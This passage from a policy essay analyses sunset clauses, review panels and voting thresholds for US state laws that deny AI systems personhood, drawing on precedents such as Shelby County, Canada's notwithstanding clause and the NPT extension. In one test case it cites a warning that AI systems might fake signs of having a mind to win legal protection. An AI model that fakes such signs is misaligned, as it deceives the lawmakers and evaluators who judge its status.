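For the 2006 renewal, committees held many hearings and collected more than 15,000 pages of evidence. The bill passed the House by 390 votes to 33 and the Senate by 98 to 0. But supporters worried that reopening the list of covered places would break up that majority, and the House rejected a proposal to update the formula. Congress spent much more effort studying whether discrimination continued in the listed places than whether those were still the right places to list.

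In 2009 the Supreme Court avoided ruling on whether the renewal was constitutional, but warned that current conditions had to justify the current burdens on the states. Congress did not respond, and in June 2013 the court struck down the formula by five votes to four in *Shelby County v. Holder*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress had relied on decades-old data with no logical relation to the present. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, writing that Congress had found ample evidence of continuing discrimination in the covered places, and that the progress there showed the law was working.

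Section 5 remained law, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere. The House passed bills with a new formula in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate passed neither.

A five-year term for the 2006 act would have forced Congress to vote again in 2011, two years after the court's warning. Under the 25-year term, Congress had no deadline before 2031. A shorter term would not have saved the act by itself, though, because the formula was already outdated when Congress renewed it.

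A court would probably not strike down an exclusion law for the same reason. *Shelby County* depended on Congress treating some states differently from others, which a state's own definition of "person" does not do. The risk is instead that the law's terms will stop fitting the technology. Ehrett already thinks Ohio's definition of AI would cover calculators. If a legislature renewed that definition for 25 years because a large majority still supported the ban, courts would have to apply it to systems its drafters had never seen.

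### Canada's five-year limit

Canada uses a much shorter term for a power that many people consider dangerous. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain Charter rights, including freedom of expression and religion. The declaration expires after five years at most, though legislators can renew it. The Charter also requires an election at least every five years, so voters get a say before any renewal.

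When a declaration expires, the law stays in force, but people can challenge it in court under the rights the declaration covered. The expiry of an exclusion law would also return the question to judges.

Quebec eased its law on commercial signs as a deadline approached. In December 1988 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the province could not require signs to be only in French. Within days, Quebec passed a new law that still banned other languages on outdoor signs, and protected it with a declaration under the notwithstanding clause. In 1993, with the declaration about to expire, the province allowed other languages as long as French was clearly predominant, and did not renew the declaration.

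The same party won the 1989 election, so a change of government does not explain the decision. In 1993 a United Nations committee had also found that the sign law violated freedom of expression. As with American surveillance powers, the expiry date gave lawmakers an occasion to respond to an outside event.

In 2024, Quebec's legislature extended the declaration protecting a different law by five years. The law, passed in 2019, bars teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Critics still thought it violated the rights of religious minorities, but the governing party had won re-election with a larger majority in 2022, which gave it no reason to change its mind.

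If an election is held before a law comes up for renewal, voters can remove the people who passed it. The election offers less protection to a minority that most voters do not support. AI systems cannot vote, and a digital mind, if one ever existed, would depend entirely on humans to raise its interests in the campaign.

### The chance of surviving a century

Each renewal date is also another chance for a rule to end. If a rule has the same chance p of renewal every time, its chance of lasting 100 years under terms of k years is

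p^(100/k − 1)

A rule with ten-year terms must be renewed nine times to last a century, in years 10, 20 and so on up to 90. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, the rule survives the century with a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 0.63. A rule with 25-year terms needs only three renewals, so its probability is 0.95³, or about 0.86.

| Length of term | Renewals in 100 years | Survival if each renewal is 99% likely | 95% likely | 80% likely |
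|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 19 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| 10 years | 9 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 20 years | 4 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 25 years | 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

A small change in the chance of renewal matters as much as a large change in the length of the term. To match the 0.86 chance of survival under 25-year terms, a rule with ten-year terms would need a renewal chance of about 98.3 percent. A legislature could achieve part of that increase by making accidental lapses less likely, for example by requiring officials to announce the expiry date a year ahead.

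The calculation assumes that every renewal is equally likely and that one result does not affect the next, but neither is quite true. In Israel, temporary laws were more likely to be extended if the Knesset had already extended them before. Congress has renewed the Dickey-Wicker Amendment 30 times in a row. If each renewal had an independent 95 percent chance, a run that long would happen only about one time in five, so the real chance of each renewal was probably higher. Rules with short terms may therefore last longer than the table implies, partly because legislators stop thinking about them.

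It is not always good for a rule to survive review. If legislators had good reasons to end the rule in half of the cases where one wasn't renewed, those cases would be successes for the sunset clause, and the other half would be accidents. An accidental lapse of an exclusion law would usually be easy to repair, as it was for Israel's cloning ban.

Longer terms mean a longer wait for the next scheduled vote after new evidence appears, a disadvantage the table does not include. If important evidence is equally likely to appear at any point in a term, the average wait is half the term. That is two and a half years with five-year terms, five years with ten-year terms and twelve and a half years with 25-year terms.

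### Terms and the pace of AI

Twelve and a half years is a long time to wait in this field. Idaho passed its exclusion law eight months before ChatGPT came out. Now, less than five years after the law passed, companies sell AI agents that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Rost predicted in The Regulatory Review in June 2026 that the exclusion laws would still be in force when AI systems bore little resemblance to those that existed when legislators wrote the laws. This has arguably already happened with the Idaho law.

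Evidence about how AI systems work internally is also growing quickly, though it settles fewer questions. Rost cites an April 2026 publication in which researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported finding structures inside its model that resemble representations of emotions and influence what the model does. They cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. Reviewers in 2027 would have more findings to discuss than reviewers in 2025, but they might not agree any more about what the findings mean.

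The survey of 582 AI researchers by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues gives a rough idea of when the question might become pressing. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI systems would have inner experience was 1 percent by the end of 2024, 25 percent by 2034 and 70 percent by 2100. A sample of the American public gave a median of 30 percent by 2034. Rost's figure of 25 to 30 percent within ten years appears to combine the two groups.

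A straight line between the later two estimates gives about 26 percent by 2036, when a ten-year law passed in 2026 would expire, and about 37 percent by 2051, when a 25-year law would. That 11-point difference is smaller than the estimated rise between 2024 and 2034. If these estimates are roughly right, the first review date matters more than the later ones.

These estimates should not carry much weight. Knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone an expert on consciousness, and the respondents were guessing about something nobody can measure. The survey also did not cover the other matters a review would consider. Evidence about who pays when an AI agent causes damage could come much sooner, because courts will have real cases to decide.

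A generation is therefore too long to wait for the first review of an exclusion law. Idaho would first review its law in 2041 under Jefferson's 19-year term, or in 2052 under the 30-year term that his method gives today. A term that long might suit a rule based on stable facts, but very little about AI systems has been stable since 2022.

A term of one or two years is too short to gather the evidence a review needs. Utah's lawmakers had almost nothing to evaluate when their AI office first came up for renewal. The European Commission recommends collecting three to four years of data before evaluating a law, and a serious review takes perhaps another year. A two-year term also did not make Congress start its debate on Section 702 early, and very short terms wear out the people who have to prepare for each vote.

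These considerations favour a first term of about five to eight years. In five years, every seat in the legislatures of Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee would be up for election at least once before the vote. The exact length should fit the state's legislative calendar. North Dakota's legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years, so a five-year term on its 2023 law would end in 2028, when no regular session is due. A six-year term would end in 2029, when the legislature is due to meet.

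Later terms could be longer if the first review found that little had changed. Compared with ten-year terms throughout, a first term of six years followed by ten-year terms brings the first vote forward by four years and requires ten renewals in a century instead of nine. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, the extra one lowers the law's chance of surviving the century only from 0.63 to 0.60.

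None of this fits a ban on superintelligence very well. The technology may change even faster, so legislators would need to review the ban more often than every six years, preferably in a way that leaves it in force, as France's revision dates do for its bioethics laws. A decisive finding could also come in the first year of any term, so the law could state an exit condition that opens a review before the scheduled date.

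## What majority renewal should require

Most sunset clauses let a legislature renew a law by the same vote it needs to pass a bill, usually a simple majority. The researchers who ran the Israeli interrogation experiments suggested requiring a larger majority, because people tend to favour a rule that is already in force. That would make routine renewal harder, but also let a minority end a rule that most legislators want to keep.

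### Renewing a rule, amending it and deleting its end date

Legislators can renew an expiring rule for another term, amend its content, or delete its end date so that it becomes permanent. Each decision can have its own voting threshold, but a high threshold for one does little if legislators can get the same result through another.

Suppose a chamber of 100 requires 67 votes to renew a bar on AI personhood but only 51 to pass any other law. If 55 members support the bar, they can't renew it, but they can pass a law deleting its end date. They could also let it lapse and pass an identical law the next day.

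The threshold for amendments affects what the chamber can choose. Suppose renewal needs 67 of 100 votes, and 40 members want the full bar, 30 want a narrower one that allows small trials, and 30 want no bar. If an amendment needs 51 votes, the 60 members who think the bar is too broad can narrow it, and the 70 who want some bar can then renew the narrower version. If an amendment also needs 67, those 60 can't narrow the bar, and the chamber can only renew it in full or let it lapse.

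Canada's constitution makes it much harder to abolish a sunset clause than to renew a measure under it. Quebec's legislature can renew a declaration under the notwithstanding clause by an ordinary majority, as it did in 2024. Abolishing the five-year limit on such declarations would take a constitutional amendment, with the consent of the federal Parliament and at least seven of the ten provinces, representing at least half the population.

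### Ackerman's rising majority

The best-known proposal for a higher renewal threshold comes from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). It covers emergency powers in the months after a major terrorist attack, when a government might detain people without the evidence it would normally need.

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or up to two if the legislature is not sitting | Executive alone |
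| Next two or three months | Majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Every two months after that | 80% |

Regular votes would make politicians, the press and the public keep asking whether the emergency powers were still necessary. The rising threshold would then put those powers on "the path to extinction", since a divided society can't sustain 80 percent support for long unless the attacks continue.

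Ackerman also expects the rising threshold to affect behaviour before any vote fails. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who care about civil liberties can vote for the powers just after an attack and against them later, without looking weak. In Ackerman's example, the final vote is 79 to 21 in favour, which falls short of the threshold, so the emergency ends. The government could not then declare a new one with 51 votes, because the threshold for a new declaration would fall in stages, at the same pace as it had risen.

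The main objection to an 80 percent threshold is that 21 members out of 100 could end powers that the other 79 consider necessary. Ackerman assumes that governments are more likely to keep emergency powers too long than to give them up too early. That is often true, but a terrorist group can stay dangerous for years, and a minority can underestimate the threat. Ackerman criticises Poland's constitution, which allows a 90-day emergency and a single 60-day extension, because the powers then end whether or not the danger has passed. An 80 percent threshold could also end powers while the danger remains.

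Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, doubt that repeated votes would encourage moderation. They draw on Cass Sunstein's work on how groups whose members mostly agree become more extreme as they deliberate, while doubters keep quiet to protect their reputations. A supermajority requirement may make this worse, though Tribe and Gudridge concede that nobody can know in advance. Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, argues that Ackerman's own diagnosis rules out his remedy. For example, if politicians exploit fear to gain power, they have little reason to adopt a law that would stop them.

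Ackerman's threshold rises because he assumes that an emergency ought to end. Supporters of a human-primacy rule don't assume that the rule ought to end, and many critics want it to last exactly as long as the facts justify it. A rising threshold could make some sense for a law declaring AI systems non-conscious, since surveyed AI researchers expect inner experience in AI to become more likely over time. But the danger of letting a rule lapse may grow over the same period if that rule keeps powerful systems under human control, which is a reason not to make its renewal harder.

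### Section 37 of South Africa's constitution

South Africa has the closest existing equivalent. Section 37 of its constitution, as reproduced by the legal publisher Acts Online, limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs at least 60 percent. The fuller text in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2* also requires a public debate before each extension and lets courts decide whether an extension is valid.

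Ackerman calls this a breakthrough, but notes that a dominant party could meet the threshold alone. An extension needs 240 votes in the 400-seat Assembly. The African National Congress won 266 seats in 1999 but 159 in 2024, when it would have needed 81 votes from other parties. The protection from a fixed percentage therefore depends heavily on how voters divide the seats among parties.

The 60 percent requirement has apparently never been tested. The Republic of South Africa's *State of Emergency Bill* (1997) set out how the president would use section 37, but no president appears to have declared an emergency under that section. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used another law to declare a national state of disaster, which a minister could extend a month at a time without a vote in Parliament. The state of disaster lasted from March 2020 to April 2022.

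Only a state of emergency allows the departures from the Bill of Rights described in section 37, so a state of disaster gives the government less power. The government may have chosen the disaster law simply because it suited a pandemic better. Whatever the reason, the restrictions lasted two years, and the government never needed 240 votes to continue them.

### Vote margins on AI personhood

Oklahoma's exclusion bill had enough support in the state's House to meet any of these thresholds. PRIA's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, records votes of 7 to 0 and 14 to 0 in House committees, then 94 to 2 in the full House on 23 March. The bill had sponsors from both parties. Rost's article in The Regulatory Review calls it an AI consciousness bill, but the summary in BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) mentions only personhood.

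The table treats the Oklahoma House vote as if it had been a renewal and counts thresholds as shares of all 101 members.

| Threshold | Votes needed | Supporters who must drop out before renewal fails | Members needed to block renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 51 | 44 of 94 | 51 |
| 60% | 61 | 34 of 94 | 41 |
| Two-thirds | 68 | 27 of 94 | 34 |
| 80% | 81 | 14 of 94 | 21 |

Under a two-thirds rule, the bar's supporters could lose 26 votes and still renew it without making concessions or hearing from any experts. If they lost 27, that third of the chamber could end it. A supermajority rule therefore forces no reconsideration while support is broad, then suddenly gives a minority a great deal of power.

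How soon that happens depends on how fast opinion changes. If support started at 93 percent and fell by three percentage points a year, it would be 63 percent at the end of a ten-year term, enough to renew the bar under a 60 percent threshold but not a two-thirds one. If support fell by one point a year, it would be 83 percent, enough to renew the bar even under an 80 percent threshold.

Despite the House vote, the Oklahoma bill never became law. It joined the list of bills awaiting a vote in the full Senate on 21 April, and BillTrack50 lists it as dead on 14 May. If the bill had been meant to renew an existing bar on AI personhood that expired in 2026, the bar would have lapsed even though 94 of 101 House members were in favour of it. Lowering the threshold for renewal does not prevent this kind of lapse if the vote is never scheduled.

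Votes on older laws show what happens once opinion divides. The percentages below are shares of the votes cast.

| Vote | In favour | 60% rule | Two-thirds rule | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act, House, 2006 (390–33) | 92% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| USA FREEDOM Act, House, 2015 (338–88) | 79% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Section 702 for 45 days, House, 2026 (261–111) | 70% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
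| USA FREEDOM Act, Senate, 2015 (67–32) | 68% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Section 702 for three years, House, 2026 (235–191) | 55% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An 80 percent rule would have defeated the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records, by three votes in the House. The 45-day extension of Section 702, which changed nothing, would have met a two-thirds threshold, while the three-year bill with some reforms would have missed even 60 percent. These comparisons are rough, because members would have bargained differently under different rules. But a short extension without changes is often the option that the most legislators can accept, so a supermajority rule could encourage the default renewals it was supposed to prevent.

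### The minority's veto

In the imaginary chamber where 45 members favour a human-primacy rule, 30 oppose it and 25 are indifferent, supporters need six of the indifferent members to renew it by majority. They need 15 if the threshold is 60 percent and 22 if it is two-thirds. If it is 80 percent, they lose even if they win over all 25.

There is a reasonable case for giving opponents this much power. Supporters who need 22 extra votes have more reason to produce evidence, or to narrow the rule, than supporters who need six. The veto could also help legislators who take the possibility of digital minds seriously, since they will probably be a minority for a long time.

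But opponents can use a veto to demand things that have nothing to do with AI. Until 2010, California's legislature needed two-thirds of each chamber to pass a budget. In February 2009 Abel Maldonado, a Republican state senator, cast a deciding vote for the budget after his colleagues agreed to put a new primary election system on the ballot. Voters adopted that system in June 2010, and in November they lowered the budget threshold to a simple majority. Section 702 lapsed partly because of a dispute over an appointment, and a higher threshold would make that kind of bargaining easier.

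Opponents of renewal would have little to bargain with if the law were an exclusion law, but a lot if it were a ban on superintelligence. If renewing the ban took a two-thirds vote in a 100-member chamber, 34 members could threaten to let it expire, which would allow companies to start building superintelligence, unless they got what they wanted. The ban could then end even though the other 66 members wanted to keep it.

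May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* explains two of them, which are that the rule treats all voters the same and that it treats both outcomes the same. A two-thirds requirement for renewal fails the second condition, because the law ends whether members vote 60 to 40 for renewal or 60 to 40 against it. The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*, a review of Melissa Schwartzberg's book on supermajority rules, concludes that such rules should be suspect wherever people believe in the equal political dignity of voters.

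Treating the outcomes differently can still be sensible if one mistake is much worse than the other. Let L be the harm of ending a rule that is still justified, and C the harm of keeping one that isn't. If p is the chance that the rule is still justified, keeping it does less expected harm when

p > C / (C + L)

If wrongly ending a ban on superintelligence would be nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it, legislators should renew the ban even if they think there is only a little more than a 10 percent chance that it is justified. Requiring a supermajority would make renewal harder when it should be easier. For an exclusion law, someone who thinks wrongly keeping the law does twice as much harm as wrongly ending it would want more than a two-thirds chance that the law is justified before renewing it.

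The formula doesn't give a voting threshold, because the share of legislators who support a rule is not the probability that it is justified. It also doesn't determine what the harms are. People who value the law as a statement of human dignity would set L much higher than people who fear mistreating digital minds, so an argument about the threshold would soon become an argument about the law itself.

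### Other ways to approve a renewal

The simplest alternative is an ordinary majority vote on a bill that does nothing except renew or revise the rule. The constitutions of Idaho, North Dakota, Tennessee and Utah already require recorded votes on the final passage of bills, so voters could see how each member voted. Requiring a separate bill would also stop legislators from combining the renewal of an exclusion law with dozens of similar renewals, without giving a minority a veto. These requirements don't guarantee serious study, since Oklahoma's 94 to 2 vote was also recorded and on a separate bill.

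A duty to vote is also weak if nothing happens when legislators ignore it. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required both houses of Congress to meet every six months to consider whether to end each national emergency, but for decades they didn't. Presidents can extend an emergency each year without Congress, and have kept the one declared over Iran in November 1979 in force for more than 45 years. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* calls this an "exit problem", in which the law explains in detail how an emergency begins but sets only open-ended standards for renewing it. A sunset clause would avoid this failure because the exclusion law would end if legislators skipped the vote.

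Renewal could also require a referendum. Switzerland's constitution lets the federal government collect its income tax and value-added tax only until a fixed date, and an extension needs a majority of voters and of the cantons. In March 2018, 84 percent voted to extend both taxes from 2020 to 2035. These taxes provide most of the federal government's revenue, so few people would have considered voting no. Voters would be freer to choose in a referendum on an exclusion law, because a lapse would do them little harm. But they could only accept or reject the law as written, whereas a legislature could narrow it.

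A state could also require approval by two successive legislatures, with an election in between. Delaware amends its constitution this way, with two-thirds votes in both chambers each time and no referendum. The delay would help if an accident involving AI had just frightened legislators, because they would have time to calm down before the second vote. But requiring a second approval would double the number of votes a rule has to pass. With ten-year terms and a 95 percent chance of approval at each vote, a rule's chance of lasting a century would fall from 63 percent to about 40 percent.

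That is a demanding requirement for renewal, but it might be sensible for deleting the end date. Members who want a permanent rule can wait for a second vote, because they can keep renewing the temporary one in the meantime.

### The treaty that lost its end date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons and commits all of them to negotiate on disarmament. After 25 years, its members had to meet and decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not list ending it as an option.

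The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. Indonesia and several other countries proposed a series of 25-year periods, which would have kept a regular deadline. Canada gathered support for an indefinite extension from more than 100 of the 178 members, so the result was no longer in doubt. On 11 May the conference adopted the indefinite extension without a vote.

To win the extension, supporters agreed to a package that included a stronger system of reviews every five years, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. In 1996 governments finished negotiating the nuclear test ban that the package had asked for, but it is still not in force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Countries without nuclear weapons can complain about this at every review conference, but they can no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

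The thresholds were also very uneven. A majority could remove the end date, but restoring one would take an amendment, which would need approval from all five nuclear-armed members and every other member on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Supporters of permanence, however, argued with good reason that a country is more likely to give up nuclear weapons if it knows its neighbours must do the same permanently. A ban on superintelligence would depend on similar trust between rival companies and countries, so a fixed expiry date might weaken it from the start. An exclusion law doesn't depend on such trust, because Idaho's courts can refuse to treat AI systems as persons whatever other states do.

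### Binding a later legislature

American legislatures can't protect an end date from their successors by ordinary statute, because the accepted rule is that one legislature may not bind the next. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes and challenges this rule, which the Supreme Court treats as an axiom. If Idaho passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote to remove an end date, a later majority could repeal that requirement and then remove the date. A later majority could also repeal a two-thirds requirement for renewal. A chamber could put either requirement in its rules of procedure, but it could also change those rules.

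The U.S. Constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, even by unanimous vote. A state constitution could similarly set a maximum term for any law that denies legal status to AI systems, and let an ordinary majority renew the law for further terms but not make it permanent.

Adopting such a provision would be difficult. In all four states with exclusion laws, voters must approve constitutional amendments. North Dakota's legislature can propose one by a majority, while Idaho's and Utah's need two-thirds of each chamber. Tennessee requires a majority in one legislature and two-thirds in the next. Legislators who can win a vote by 94 to 2 could also use this process to add a permanent bar on AI personhood to the constitution, which would make it much harder for a later legislature to correct.

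A constitution also has to be harder to change than ordinary law, or it protects nothing. Israel has Basic Laws instead of a single constitution, and a majority of the Knesset's members can amend many of them. Dishon (2018) points out in *Temporary Constitutional Amendments as a Means to Undermine the Democratic Order* that a stable governing coalition already has that majority. In 2009 the Knesset temporarily amended the rules to allow a two-year budget, so the government faced fewer budget votes that could bring it down. It then extended the arrangement. In 2013 Moshe Gafni told the Knesset that from 2015 there would be only annual budgets, "Period", but the Knesset approved the two-year arrangement again in 2015 and 2016. The government returned to an annual budget, for 2019, only after a Supreme Court ruling in 2017.

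## A review clause for a human-primacy rule, drafted and tested

A legislature can't use an ordinary statute to stop later legislatures from deleting an end date, but it can write a clause that is hard to ignore. The example below is for a state that passes an exclusion law in 2027. A real bill would need more legal detail.

1. This law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and expires on 30 June 2033. The legislature may renew it for up to ten years at a time.
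2. By 1 January 2028, the governor and the leaders of both parties in each chamber each appoint one member of a five-person review panel. The chief justice fills any seat still empty after 30 days. Members may not have a financial interest in an AI company. Within a year, the panel publishes a list of findings that would lead it to recommend a change. By 30 June 2032, it reports on whether AI systems have minds, who pays when they cause harm, and how much power they and their developers hold. It attaches a draft bill for any change it recommends.
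3. In the 2033 session, each chamber holds a recorded vote on a bill that does nothing except renew, change or end this law. If no committee has sent the bill to the full chamber by the middle of the session, it goes there automatically. A majority of members can pass it.
4. If this law expires, AI systems return to the legal position they would have had without it. Expiry does not make any AI system a legal person. Renewal does not approve any court's or agency's reading of this law.
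5. If no renewal has become law by 30 June 2033, and neither chamber has voted one down, this law stays in force until 30 June 2034. This extension can happen only once in each term.

### Reasons for each part

The six-year term falls within the five-to-eight-year range that the evidence on intervals supports. It also puts a state election between the report and the vote, so voters can ask candidates about the findings.

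The report comes first because legislators often renew laws without evidence. Most of the Israeli temporary laws that researchers studied closely had no provision for evaluation. The chief justice has a role because in Canada a review deadline passed before anyone had chosen a committee. The list of findings should make it harder for either side to invent a new test later, as Israel's finance ministry allegedly did with the national service trial. The draft bill follows the example of Australia, where Senator Patterson turned the Lockhart committee's recommendations into legislation within a year.

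Part 3 requires a separate bill because renewing the Dickey-Wicker Amendment inside a budget has left it almost unchanged. The bill goes to the full chamber automatically because an exclusion bill in Oklahoma died waiting for a Senate vote. The threshold is a simple majority because a higher one would give a minority a veto without making anyone study the evidence.

The fallback in part 4 should help legislators vote on the merits, because they would know that a lapse confers no rights. The sentence about renewal is included because an appeals court took Congress's repeated renewals of Dickey-Wicker as some evidence that Congress accepted the government's reading.

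The bridging period protects against accidental lapses like that of Israel's cloning ban, which lasted almost three months. It has to be short, because lawmakers lost their sense of urgency about Section 702 once they knew that surveillance could continue until March 2027. It doesn't apply if a chamber votes the renewal down, since that lapse would be deliberate.

A later majority could still repeal the whole clause, or hide the repeal in a longer bill.

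### Exit conditions as a supplement to dates

If important evidence appeared in 2029, these five parts would not require a vote on it until 2033. An exit condition could bring the vote forward.

*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, a blog essay, divides possible exit conditions into four classes. It discusses a different policy, preventing the creation of digital minds while certain conditions hold, but the same classes are useful for human-primacy rules.

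| Class | Examples from the essay | What a legislature would have to define |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Low risk of large-scale digital suffering or of interference with AI safety | How low, and who measures it |
| Technology | Reliable monitoring of states that matter to a digital mind's welfare | What counts as reliable |
| Knowledge | Good evidence about which systems are digital minds and what their interests are | Which experts must agree, and how many |
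| Society | Democratic support for another approach; institutions to protect digital minds | Whether a poll, an election or a vote would show support |

The Pro-Human AI Declaration's condition for lifting its ban on superintelligence combines the last two classes.

The essay leaves open which conditions to adopt, and raises the worry that a condition may look fine in theory but be too hard to define concretely. In practice, a knowledge condition might have to depend on whether the relevant experts have converged. But neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers could converge on different answers, so the condition would still be hard to define.

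The essay also recommends setting stricter conditions where a change would be hard to reverse, and choosing conditions based on what would replace the rule. It calls for a way to adjust them as circumstances change, which a scheduled renewal would provide.

Anthropic has already had trouble defining conditions of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, originally required stricter safeguards whenever a model reached a stated level of ability. Anthropic (2026) reported that these levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such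 studies finish.

If an exit condition ended a law automatically, that kind of ambiguity could be very costly. It is safer for the condition to open a review, because a false alarm then costs only some hearings and a vote. A sixth part of the clause could read:

6. The vote in part 3 takes place in the next regular session if four panel members find that new evidence could change the case for this law. It also does so if a court finds that nobody is liable for a serious injury because an AI system acted on its own.

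The court ruling would be much easier to recognise than a change in the science of consciousness, and it could come first. AI Frontiers warns that when an advanced AI agent causes harm on its own, it may be hard to prove that any particular person or company was at fault.

### Different terms for different parts of a rule

A single schedule may not suit a whole human-primacy rule, because some mistakes are much harder to undo than others. *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, from the same blog, distinguishes between protecting digital minds from mistreatment and integrating them into society, for example by letting them own property or vote. AI Frontiers similarly separates a limited status for liability from welfare protections and from political rights.

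If a state banned cruelty to AI systems and later learned that they felt nothing, it could repeal the ban and would have lost little. The ban wouldn't have to make AI systems persons, just as laws against animal cruelty don't make animals persons. But if the state gave AI systems the vote, they could help elect the legislature that would have to take the vote away. The parts of a rule that keep humans in control should therefore stay in force by default, while the parts that deny AI systems moral or legal standing can safely expire.

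| Part of the rule | Schedule | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Review every two or three years | Ban continues |
| Bar on AI voting and holding public office | Review every ten years | Bar continues |
| Bar on AI owning property and making contracts | Expires after six years, then every ten | Courts decide after the bridging period |
| Declaration that AI systems are not conscious | Expires after six years, then every ten | State law takes no position |

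The bar on AI systems owning property is the hardest to classify. A system with its own assets might pay for the damage it causes, which is a reason to let the bar expire. But wealth would also give the system power. A legislature could renew the general bar and allow a small trial with a limit on how much each system may own.

*Three kinds of digital minds governance* also gives a reason to doubt that protection and integration can stay separate. The most capable AI systems already have abilities that would give them a wide range of interests if they mattered morally. If the first digital minds are systems like these, protection from cruelty may be much less than they deserve. A legislature that accepted this argument could still start with protection, because protection would be easier to reverse than integration.

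### Four test cases

Suppose a state passes an exclusion law in 2027 with all six parts of the clause, and the science of consciousness has not advanced by 2032. The panel reports that experts still disagree, and both chambers renew the law for ten years. This is a good result, because legislators looked at the evidence and could have decided otherwise. The panel would also have five years of evidence on liability to examine. But the panel could mistake a lack of research for a lack of change. If universities had avoided the subject because they thought the law had settled it, as Rost fears, the panel would find little new work to read. The 2042 panel could also just copy the 2032 report.

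A shift in expert opinion would test the early vote. Suppose four panel members conclude in 2029 that some AI systems probably have experiences. The vote is then held in 2030, or in 2031 in North Dakota. The panel proposes a bill that keeps the bar on personhood but forbids needless cruelty to these systems. Legislators have to vote on the law, but they don't have to accept the panel's proposal. Those who believe that only humans can be persons have no reason to change their minds about the bar, and the systems can't campaign. The experts could also be wrong. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* warns that if apparent signs of a mind bring legal protection, AI systems will have an incentive to fake them. The clause also has a drafting error, because it doesn't say whether an early vote replaces the one in 2033.

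Now suppose that in 2033 the House passes a full renewal, the Senate passes a narrower version, and neither gives way. The bridging period keeps the existing law in force for another year, but mostly the same members would return to the same dispute in early 2034, because Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee hold legislative elections in even-numbered years. Missing the first deadline would therefore make missing the second more likely. If legislators had a 10 percent chance of missing each one, the risk of a lapse would be higher than the 1 percent expected if the chances were independent. North Dakota would not have a regular session before the bridging period ended, so its bridging period would have to last until 2035.

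The House also has little reason to compromise in 2033, because the bridging period gives it the full bar for another year. If the two chambers still disagree in 2034, the law ends and the courts take over. That is tolerable for an exclusion law but would be dangerous for a ban on superintelligence. The chambers might instead keep extending the law one year at a time, as Congress has done with flood insurance. The clause would require a separate vote for each extension but would not prevent them. A minimum term of four years would discourage short extensions, although a majority could waive it.

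In the last case, AI companies lobby for the law to lapse. They might hope that a court would then hold an AI system responsible for an accident instead of its developer. The Regulatory Review article by Rost adds that companies could use claims about AI's moral status to resist regulation. In the imaginary chamber with 45 supporters, 30 opponents and 25 indifferent members, the companies would win if 20 of the indifferent members did not vote for renewal. If the law were permanent, they would need 21 of them to vote for repeal, which is usually harder than persuading politicians to do nothing.

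Part 3 prevents the companies from winning just by persuading a committee chair to hold back the bill. They could still try to influence the panel's evidence, most of which would come from their own systems. *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, another essay from the blog, warns that developers with money at stake may exploit loopholes in the definitions of these signs or make the signs harder to detect.

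The panel would therefore need direct access to the systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). A state could ask for the same, but might struggle to compel a company based elsewhere.

Making a lapse less valuable to the companies would probably help more. A separate, permanent law could keep developers and users liable for harm done by their AI systems, whatever legal status those systems have. That would also address the Oklahoma sponsor's concern about companies shifting blame. Some companies might even lobby for renewal, because an AI system without legal standing cannot make claims against its owner.

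### Whether a renewable commitment is a commitment

Critics of end dates can argue that a promise is worth little if people can reconsider it once it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic's safety policy is a recent example. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company had committed in 2023 to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

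Anthropic gave three main reasons. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that the risks were serious, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead".

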